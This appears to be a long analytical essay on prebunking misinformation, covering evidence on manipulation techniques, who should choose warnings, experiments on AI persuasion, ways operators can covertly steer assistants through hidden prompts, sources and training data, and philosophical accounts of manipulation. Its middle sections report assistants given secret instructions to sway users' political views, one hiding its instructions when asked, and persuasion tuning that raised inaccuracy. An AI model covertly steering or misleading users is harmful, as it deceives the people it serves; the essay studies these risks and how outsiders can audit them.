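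That message leaves the question open, so it doesn't refute the claim that the vaccine killed him. In McGuire's experiments, refutation gave most of the protection. Officials who wait for the evidence therefore probably protect people less, but officials who refute a claim before the evidence is in will sometimes make people resistant to the truth.

### Whether techniques are a neutral choice

Technique-based prebunking seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to decide in advance which claims are false. Big Think describes the videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* as "non-partisan".

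Williams thinks the approach rests on a mistake, because no feature of a claim's wording can settle whether it is true. *Bad News* teaches six techniques that van der Linden presents as the building blocks of misinformation: discrediting opponents, appealing to emotion, polarising people, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Williams argues that four of them turn up in reliable content too. Reliable newspapers discredit people when they expose frauds. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional. Feminists and anti-racists have polarised opinion. Some conspiracies are real, such as the efforts of senior Catholic clergy to cover up child abuse.

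Williams leaves out impersonation and trolling. Impersonation is an awkward case for him because an account that pretends to be the election office is deceptive by definition, so it makes sense to teach people to check for impersonation.

Defenders could also answer that a technique can be a useful warning sign even if some true claims use it. Its usefulness depends on how much more common it is in false claims than in true ones. The likelihood ratio measures this as the share of false claims that use the technique divided by the share of true claims that do. Multiplying the original odds that a claim is false by this ratio gives the new odds after a reader spots the technique.

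Guo and colleagues, for example, found appeals to authority in about 65% of fact-checked claims, most of which were false. They give no separate figure for true claims, but if 60% of true claims also appeal to authority, the likelihood ratio is 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.08. If 10% of the claims a reader meets are false, spotting an appeal to authority then raises the odds that a claim is false from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.120, which is a probability of 10.7%.

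At the same rates, 100 of every 1,000 claims would be false. Of those, 65 would appeal to authority, as would 540 of the 900 true claims. A reader who rejected all 605 claims that appeal to authority would be wrong about 540 of them. Under this assumption, a reader who notices the technique learns almost nothing about whether a claim is true.

### How common the techniques are in true content

The result depends on the assumed 60%, and many researchers never collect the data needed to replace that assumption. For example, *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) reports that loaded language and attempts to sow doubt are widespread in disinformation, but it doesn't analyze trustworthy articles, so it can't show whether either technique is a sign of disinformation or just a common way to write.

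In *Facebook’s shared articles on HPV vaccination*, McKenzie, Avshman and colleagues (2024) counted techniques in articles for and against the vaccine for HPV, a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. They examined 138 of the most popular articles about the vaccine on Facebook between 2019 and 2021, of which 72 were for it, 48 were against it and the rest were mixed or neutral. The last two columns of the table apply the likelihood ratio to the technique counts. Because the vaccine is safe and effective, anti-vaccine articles are treated as false and pro-vaccine articles as true.

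| What the article does | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites public health authorities | 56% | 88% | 0.6 | 7% |
| Cites doctors or other medical authorities | 31% | 24% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Tells a personal story | 54% | 17% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Appeals to fear | 67% | 11% | 6.0 | 40% |
| Expresses mistrust of institutions | 75% | 6% | 13.5 | 60% |

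Citing a public health body was more common in articles that favoured the vaccine, which supports Williams. The figures for fear are evidence against his view, because they would have given a reader who knew nothing about vaccines good reason to be more suspicious of a frightening article.

But these ratios may not apply elsewhere. An article's stance on a vaccine doesn't determine whether every sentence in it is true, and three sources produced 62.5% of the anti-vaccine articles, so the table partly describes their house style. Most importantly, the health authorities were right on this topic. In the same count of articles about abuse in the Catholic Church, the true ones would be full of mistrust of an institution.

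A government could cite the last row of the table as evidence that mistrust of institutions is a sign of misinformation. A lesson based on that claim would work well against vaccine rumours, but it would also teach people to doubt accurate reports of official wrongdoing.

Other comparisons also find differences, though it is hard to tell how much these have to do with truth. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, compared 12,427 articles from five propaganda outlets with 2,371 from established newspapers. The propaganda used more persuasion techniques per article, especially loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, and appeals to prejudice. But more than three quarters of the propaganda articles were opinion pieces, and the share of straight reporting was over six times as large in the newspapers. Some of the difference may therefore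 be between opinion and reporting, since honest columnists use loaded language too. Propaganda is also not always false. In an earlier study of a small French sample, annotators marked at most about 30% of the propaganda articles as containing false information.

The evidence on emotion is more consistent than the evidence on style in general. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual information. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) describes the results of past studies on style as "often contradictory".

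Health campaigns also use fear because it works. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* cites an analysis of 127 studies in which frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. According to *Defining Health Misinformation*, a review of how researchers use the term, some authors call persuasive material "misinformation" or "propaganda" whether or not it is accurate. One example of material labelled this way is a fundraising video about tuberculosis in Moldova that used images of poverty and sad music.

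Some manipulation techniques seem to be more common in misinformation, so Williams goes too far in suggesting that it has no telltale signs. But the differences vary so much by technique and topic that a general lesson about spotting manipulation is a poor substitute for checking individual claims.

### Noticing pressure from any side

Defenders of technique-based prebunking have a better argument, which does not depend on these ratios. In their Instagram study, van der Linden and colleagues say that even when emotional content is sound, it is worth noticing that someone is trying to influence your feelings, because the same facts could be presented calmly and you can judge them with that in mind.

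They also apply this to officials, giving the example that President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., "repeatedly fearmongered" about unproven links between autism and Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol. Someone who had learned to recognise fearmongering might have asked for evidence, whoever was speaking.

This is a sensible goal, but it differs from telling true from false, and people may confuse the two. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, tested seven techniques found in both mainstream and misinforming media. They showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, some neutral and some with a persuasion technique added. On a six-point scale, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and with false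 claims by only 0.04, a drop that could be due to chance.

So even without training, people rated true claims lower when the claims were pushy. The effect is small, and the statements with techniques were also longer, which may explain part of it. Still, a lesson that makes people more alert to pressure could lower those ratings further unless it also teaches them that a pushy claim may be true.

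Appeals to authority raised agreement with false claims by about 0.17 points, more than any other technique, and made little difference to agreement with true ones. People could therefore use some help with false appeals to authority. But McKenzie and colleagues' figures suggest that people would reject a great deal of sound advice if they learned to distrust everyone who cites an expert.

Someone still has to choose the techniques and examples, which is the bigger difficulty. Guo and colleagues note that researchers usually pick a small set by hand. Appeals to authority are common but are not among the six techniques in van der Linden's list. Impersonation comes closest, but learning to spot an impostor would not help anyone question a real official who was wrong.

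A government that wanted to protect itself could teach people to recognize conspiracy theories and angry language, which its critics are likely to use, and leave out tactics it might use itself, such as selective statistics, empty reassurance and announcing bad news on a busy day. It could also choose examples only from its opponents. The US health department, for example, is unlikely to illustrate fearmongering with its own secretary's remarks about Tylenol. Each lesson might be sound, but people would be better prepared for attacks on the government than for pressure from it.

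### Who could make the choice

Ministries are often the first to know about upcoming stories, because journalists ask them for comment before publishing. This helps them prepare, but many of these stories are true. An accurate exposé and a smear can both look like an attack to a ministry, so ministries are likely to treat criticism as misinformation and to overlook falsehoods that help them.

An electoral commission has a narrower job and knows it better, so it can reliably refute a false polling date or a made-up identification rule. It is a much worse judge of claims about its own conduct. If people report that voting machines have failed, the commission may want to reassure voters before it knows whether the reports are true.

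Fact-checkers are usually more independent of the government, but they look for false claims. Guo and colleagues' collection covers 236 organisations, which rated 76.3% of the claims they checked false, only 4.3% true and the rest unclear. This focus is a reasonable use of fact-checkers' time, but a programme that chose its targets from these claims would do little for people who wrongly doubt true news, an error Pfänder and Altay found to be more common than believing false news. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are already spreading, so their verdict on a new rumour comes too late for prebunking.

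A panel of scientists is better placed to say whether a claim fits the evidence. But its members can still take the prevailing view for a settled fact, as the WHO's mistake shows, and they can present a judgement as a fact. Bruns and colleagues, most of whom work for the European Commission, took their true and false statements from a website that catalogues climate myths. Most of the statements are clear enough, but they marked as false the claim that emissions cannot fall sufficiently without a significant effect on the economy. What counts as "sufficient" or "significant" is partly a political question, and the Commission has its own climate policy to defend.

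A citizens' panel of a few dozen people chosen by lot would be less suited than experts to deciding whether a virus is airborne. But it could judge whether a whole list of targets seems one-sided, which experts are not especially good at. The panel would, however, depend on whoever briefs it. If officials supply the candidate claims, the panel may never hear of falsehoods that make those officials look good. A majority could also dismiss a suspicion that a minority has good reason to hold, for example because a health service has mistreated people in that minority in the past.

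Users could choose their own warnings, so that the government would not control the list. But people would probably ask for warnings about the other side's falsehoods. According to Williams, a small minority consume most of the outright false content and often seek it out because it suits them, so those who most need a warning are the least likely to request one. Users also have less choice on social media than they seem to. Van der Linden and colleagues note that Meta's algorithm directed their Instagram advert toward people it predicted would respond.

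The worst arrangement is for one body to predict the claims and rule on their truth when its own reputation is at stake. A ministry could suggest rumours to prepare for, while scientists or election officials ruled on the facts and a citizens' panel checked the list for balance. This would take longer, and some warnings would arrive after the rumour. That delay is acceptable for a claim that a minister has lied, which someone other than the minister should judge. But delaying a warning about a false polling date the day before an election could make people miss the vote, so an electoral commission should be free to act alone on the rules it administers.

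## How far an AI assistant can move opinion, and how its operator can steer it

An operator who chooses which warnings an assistant gives gains little influence if the assistant barely affects what people think. Recent experiments suggest that AI can change people's views considerably when they discuss a subject with it at length, and much less when it inserts an argument into a conversation about something else. Most of these experiments tested political persuasion, not prebunking, but the methods overlap because in both the assistant supplies facts and answers objections.

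### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and a typical policy discussion lasted 14 minutes.

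| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time, almost instantly. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, so much of its advantage probably comes from the amount of information it can supply.

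Participants were poor at detecting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children when AI persuaded them than when canvassers did, but that effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

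Opinions of candidates seem harder to move than opinions of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation shifted support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. It may also be easier to weaken people's views than to strengthen them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations meant to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen views had no such effect. If that holds more widely, a government would find it easier to make citizens unsure about a criticism than to make its own supporters more certain.

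### Covert steering in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue, which most users of an assistant rarely do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose assistant and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

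For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert steering | One openly persuasive conversation |
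|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| How much more it seemed to be trying to persuade, compared with an ordinary chatbot | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Typical amount of text about the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

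Covert steering had little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity does not explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 even among people who did receive the argument, perhaps because a sentence or two in passing is much weaker than a sustained discussion.

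The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive.

Covert steering by a government's assistant could have a larger effect, because users often raise the relevant topic themselves, as when they ask a health ministry's assistant about health. An earlier pilot by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation, because it paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations,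 five times the effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

Velez and colleagues also argue that companies have a commercial reason not to try this, because people in the covert group were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. A ministry has less reason to worry about losing users, since someone who needs to know about a benefit or a vaccine appointment can't easily go elsewhere.

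### Whether disclosure protects people

In this test, the open chatbot persuaded people even though they could tell it was trying to. Requiring a government to disclose that its assistant is arguing a case may therefore not be enough to protect the public. However, Velez and colleagues did not randomly vary disclosure, so the same long argument might have worked even better if the chatbot had hidden its purpose.

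Experiments that did vary what people knew suggest that the content of the notice matters. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of participants shown a label naming an AI or a human as the author believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds.

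Warning people that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) gave this warning to some of its 3,208 American participants before all of them talked to a model that was trying to change their view. The warning cut the change by 48%, but this figure depends on how the results are combined. In points, the reduction was 2.1, a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning, and that average is very imprecise. Adding which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

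This warning is a kind of prebunking, so it could also make people more doubtful without making them more discerning. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is reassuring. But every participant talked to a persuader, so the study can't show whether the warning would also make people discount a balanced assistant.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages implying ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made it 28% less effective at correcting the reader's beliefs. A government could use such messages to protect people from a manipulative chatbot, or to make them distrust an accurate one that contradicts the government.

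### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared ways of making a model more persuasive. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The table shows average gains on a 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
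|---|---|
| Sending the most persuasive of several possible replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Personalisation had little effect, which is surprising given public concern about individually targeted propaganda. None of the methods the researchers tried gained more than one point. Information mattered much more, and the models that made the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive.

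They were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

However, the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. An operator that only wants its assistant to be convincing could therefore misinform people without meaning to.

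The format matters too. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In the US election trial, conversations showed no such advantage over articles, but the chatbot followed a script.

Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

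### Where an operator can steer

An operator can influence a prebunking assistant at several points, and outside journalists or researchers can check some of these much more easily than others.

**The system prompt.** In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it toward the topic (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). Instructions can matter more than a model's existing leanings. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters moved 3.5 points toward a steered model's position after discussing a policy with it, but they detected no effect when the same models were not steered.

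Users noticed Grok's behaviour because it was odd. To catch subtler steering, an auditor can put the same questions to an assistant every week and look for changes. In the basic income trial, the covert assistant brought up the policy in 11% of the conversations where it had an opportunity to. Someone who held 20 such conversations would have had about a 90% chance of seeing the policy brought up at least once. A single mention is weak evidence of steering, so the auditor would need answers from an unsteered version for comparison. Asking the assistant about its instructions is unreliable, since one of the models in that trial, DeepSeek V3.2, kept them confidential when the researchers asked in simulated conversations. Outsiders can detect a change in behaviour, but they need the prompt and its earlier versions to establish the cause.

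**Approved sources.** Many assistants search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes while supplying articles from different countries' state media. The answers shifted toward the claims of the country whose media the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English.

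If an assistant cites its sources, outsiders can count how often it cites each one and check whether they support the answer. They can also ask it about matters on which the ministry and independent experts disagree. But if a newspaper never appears, they would need the list of permitted sources to tell whether the operator excluded it or the search ranked it low.

An assistant can mislead people by omission without saying anything false, much as a government can by choosing which rumours to refute. In the social media pilot, the one-sided assistant had instructions not to volunteer harms. It mainly made people less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful. It hardly changed their views on whether social media helps people stay in touch.

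Omissions are hard to detect because a short answer always leaves something out. An independent expert could list the facts that a fair answer should include, some of them embarrassing to the operator, and check many answers against the list. If the embarrassing facts were missing far more often than others of similar importance, that would be evidence of bias, though it wouldn't show who caused it.

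**Tailoring to profiles.** Personal information adds little persuasive power on average, but it can make an assistant much harder to monitor. The covert assistant in the basic income trial argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters, so no user could have seen it argue both sides. Researchers can look for this by asking identical questions from test accounts with different ages, locations and stated opinions. They would miss tailoring based on information the test accounts lacked, such as health records, and only the operator can say which data the assistant uses.

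**Choice of audience.** An operator can also choose who sees the assistant. The most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall but 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A government might therefore gain most by showing its assistant to its critics. Outsiders can see where a ministry advertises the assistant and which websites carry it. They usually can't see which groups the ministry targeted or left out, and they can't learn this from the conversations.

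Operators often test several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best score, so their choice of what to score affects how the assistant behaves. For the method in the first row of the table above, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The assistant then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had not asked for inaccuracy.

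A ministry that kept whichever version of its assistant most increased trust in the ministry would similarly be selecting for persuasion, even if its staff thought of this as quality control. Outsiders could compare successive versions and might notice more claims and more errors in the answers. To find out what the ministry was selecting for, they would need its test results and the rule it used to choose between versions.

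### State influence through training data

Governments can also influence assistants they don't operate. They do this directly by regulating developers at home. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media also influences models from other countries, because developers train them on text from the web.

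Researchers compared a large public collection of Chinese-language training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the collection) shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

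To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they further trained a small open model, Llama 2 13b, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese, so a model trained on more varied Chinese text might change less.

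Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. The study's companion website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, reports that human judges compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, including fear. The retraining experiment makes it more likely that state media is part of the cause.

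Li and colleagues found that state media made up only about 0.2% of pages in a large English web collection in 2025. But among those pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The sharp rise after mid-2024 happened mostly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets stayed available. State media makes up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. So even an honest operator working in such a language could start with a model that already leans toward a government's account.

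Laws that restrict speech have a similar effect by removing opposing views from the available text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian-language web text on some subjects disproportionately reflects the state's position because Russian laws, such as the 2023 extension of restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", suppress other views. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text before training. Filtering may well make the model more balanced, but someone has to decide which text is propaganda, and users rarely know who decided.

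### A false video about a Senate candidate

An assistant can also mislead people when its operator doesn't intend it to. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real former student said he was not the man in the video. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has made fake whistleblower videos before.

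The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The Council on Foreign Relations reports this finding in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards the month before, and nothing suggests that either company wanted to spread the claim. It also isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting AI tools. It may have posted the video for social media users and benefited from the chatbots by accident.

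Chatbots had done better two months earlier. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them pointed out that the premise was false. They probably did better because Russia had shelled the monastery in June, so reliable reports were available when NPR ran its test, whereas the accusation against Talarico was less than a day old. Researchers call such a lack of reliable information a data void.

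Prebunking assistants will often face data voids because they are meant to address rumours early. An election office could restrict its assistant to approved sources, which would probably have stopped it from repeating the Talarico video. But this would also exclude a newspaper's accurate report of a failure at the office until the office chose to approve it. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that chatbots tell users when information is limited or poorly sourced, much as officials can admit in an early warning what they don't yet know.

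## Where inoculation ends and manipulation begins

An operator can change people's minds without manipulating them. A doctor who explains why surgery is worth the risk influences the patient with reasons the patient can weigh. Manipulation works by trickery, concealment or pressure. Prebunking is hard to classify because it combines reasons with an unsettling warning and a deliberately weakened version of the opposing argument.

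A health ministry that warns people about a false infertility rumour could use the same method to convince them that an accurate newspaper report about the ministry's failings is misleading. Most people would call the second message manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to make a certain choice and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might nag her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. He might also point out something she fears about the other option and heighten that fear, which is uncomfortably close to what a forewarning does. All of these look like manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

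Almost nothing would count as manipulation if it literally had to bypass reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Tonya still thinks about what to do, and both of the ministry's messages contain arguments. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad. It would include a graphic film about texting while driving, even dressing up for a job interview, and the honest warning about the infertility rumour if that warning made anyone uneasy.

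A better version of this idea is that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. This explains how the newspaper warning can be manipulative even though it consists of arguments. Readers reason from what the ministry tells them and end up further from the truth. But people have several kinds of reasons, and the account needs to specify which ones matter. The ministry might claim that citizens have good reason to keep trusting the vaccine programme and that its warning helped them do so. A citizen could answer that she also had good reason to find out what officials had done.

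Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as trickery, in an account that *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential. He starts from the ideals that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice at hand. Manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals. The newspaper warning does this by giving readers a false belief. A warning that contained only true statements could do it too, by making people so afraid of hostile outlets that they stopped reading the news. A government can also misdirect attention by refuting only the falsehoods that hurt it. Each refutation may be accurate, but together they draw attention away from falsehoods that flatter the government.

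Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether influence is manipulative. For Noggle and Claudia Mills, manipulators try to induce beliefs or reasons that they themselves regard as faulty. Others use an objective standard, which asks whether the beliefs or reasons are in fact faulty. When the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, it presumably believed this, so by Noggle's standard it did not manipulate anyone. That seems right when the question is whom to blame. But outsiders can't observe what officials believe, so they have to judge a message by whether it is true and fair.

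Michael Klenk's account fits AI assistants better than either of these. According to Klenk, manipulators may not care whether their method shows people good reasons. A ministry fits this description if it keeps whichever version of its assistant most raises trust in the ministry without checking how that version does so, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This clearly includes an assistant with secret instructions to argue for a policy, but not a signed poster, however frightening it is. The main problem with the definition is that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, though both are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions, not necessarily their influence. That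 would cover the newspaper warning, because readers can see that the ministry is trying to influence them but not that it is trying to protect its officials. It still wouldn't cover all nagging, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention.

Open persuasion can also be more powerful than hidden influence, since a chatbot that openly argued against voters' views moved them far more than one that steered them covertly. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence for it. Citizens should therefore be able to object to a manipulative message without proving that it took away their autonomy.

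Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. An assistant could apply similar pressure by bringing up a vaccine again after the user has said no, even if everything it said was true and its purpose was obvious. The pressure would be greater if it also handled the user's benefit claim. However, pressure doesn't explain what is wrong with secret instructions, and most philosophers who discuss pressure accounts claim only that some manipulation works this way.

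Noggle later tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). He argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement, so pressure, like trickery, gets someone to make a mistake. But the patient who gives in to the doctor may have made a sensible choice, given the value of a good relationship with a doctor.

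Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, think no definition of manipulation will fit every case. When someone calls an influence manipulative, Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. This is the most practical way to judge prebunking, because people can check a message for falsehood, concealment and pressure without deciding what the three have in common.

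Manipulation can wrong people even when it benefits them, so the benefits of a manipulative campaign may be relevant but don't fully justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that manipulation is wrong unless it has some special justification, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Cohen disagrees and thinks much manipulation is harmless, such as the small tactics people use to put an insecure guest at ease. A ministry planning a prebunking campaign is rarely in either situation, because it usually has time to make its case openly and citizens may need to hold it to account.

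### Boosts and nudges

Defenders of prebunking often say that it gives people a skill instead of steering them. This claim relies on Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's (2017) distinction between boosts and nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without banning any option or changing its cost much. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out, knowing that most people will do nothing. A boost improves people's competence, for example by teaching them to understand medical statistics, and leaves them to decide how to use it.

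Boosts need people's cooperation, so their aims have to be visible and people have to be able to decline. Nudges can work without either. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention. It was more likely a boost if the change in behaviour lasts, and probably a nudge if people return to their old behaviour.

In their review of health misinformation, van der Linden and colleagues classify prebunking as a boost and conclude that people have to opt into it. That is true of someone who chooses to play *Bad News*, but many people who saw the YouTube and Instagram videos had not sought them out. They could ignore the videos, but that is not the same as opting in. Claim-based prebunking doesn't fit the description of a boost well either. A message that the election office counts only paper ballots gives people a useful fact but doesn't teach them much about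 judging the next claim.

The removal test can also give the wrong answer. The effects of many prebunking lessons fade within weeks, but those lessons may still have taught a real skill that people then forgot. A campaign that taught people to distrust a newspaper might affect them for years and so pass the test as a boost, although it gave them a prejudice and no skill.

A more revealing test is whether people can use the lesson for purposes the teacher did not choose. Someone who has learned to ask what total a percentage refers to can question figures from a newspaper, a drug company or the ministry that taught the lesson. If the ministry teaches only that its critics exaggerate, people can't use that lesson to examine the ministry's own claims.

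Even a real boost isn't automatically acceptable. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge that a compulsory school lesson limits students' autonomy. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, go further and argue that being a boost doesn't show that a policy is permissible, because any distinction that supported this inference would be circular. They are right to reject the inference. A government could teach a useful skill using examples taken only from its opponents, and that selection would be unfair even if the lesson counted as a boost.

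Some influence is unavoidable, as defenders of nudges sometimes argue, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. An assistant has to mention some fact first, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. That doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Nor does having to put some fact first entitle an assistant to choose whichever one helps the minister.

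### The publicity test

The publicity test is to ask whether the operator could openly defend a method to the people it is used on. If not, the method depends on concealment. Immanuel Kant proposed a version in 1795, arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein use a version from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out any policy that a government could not, or would not, openly justify to its citizens.

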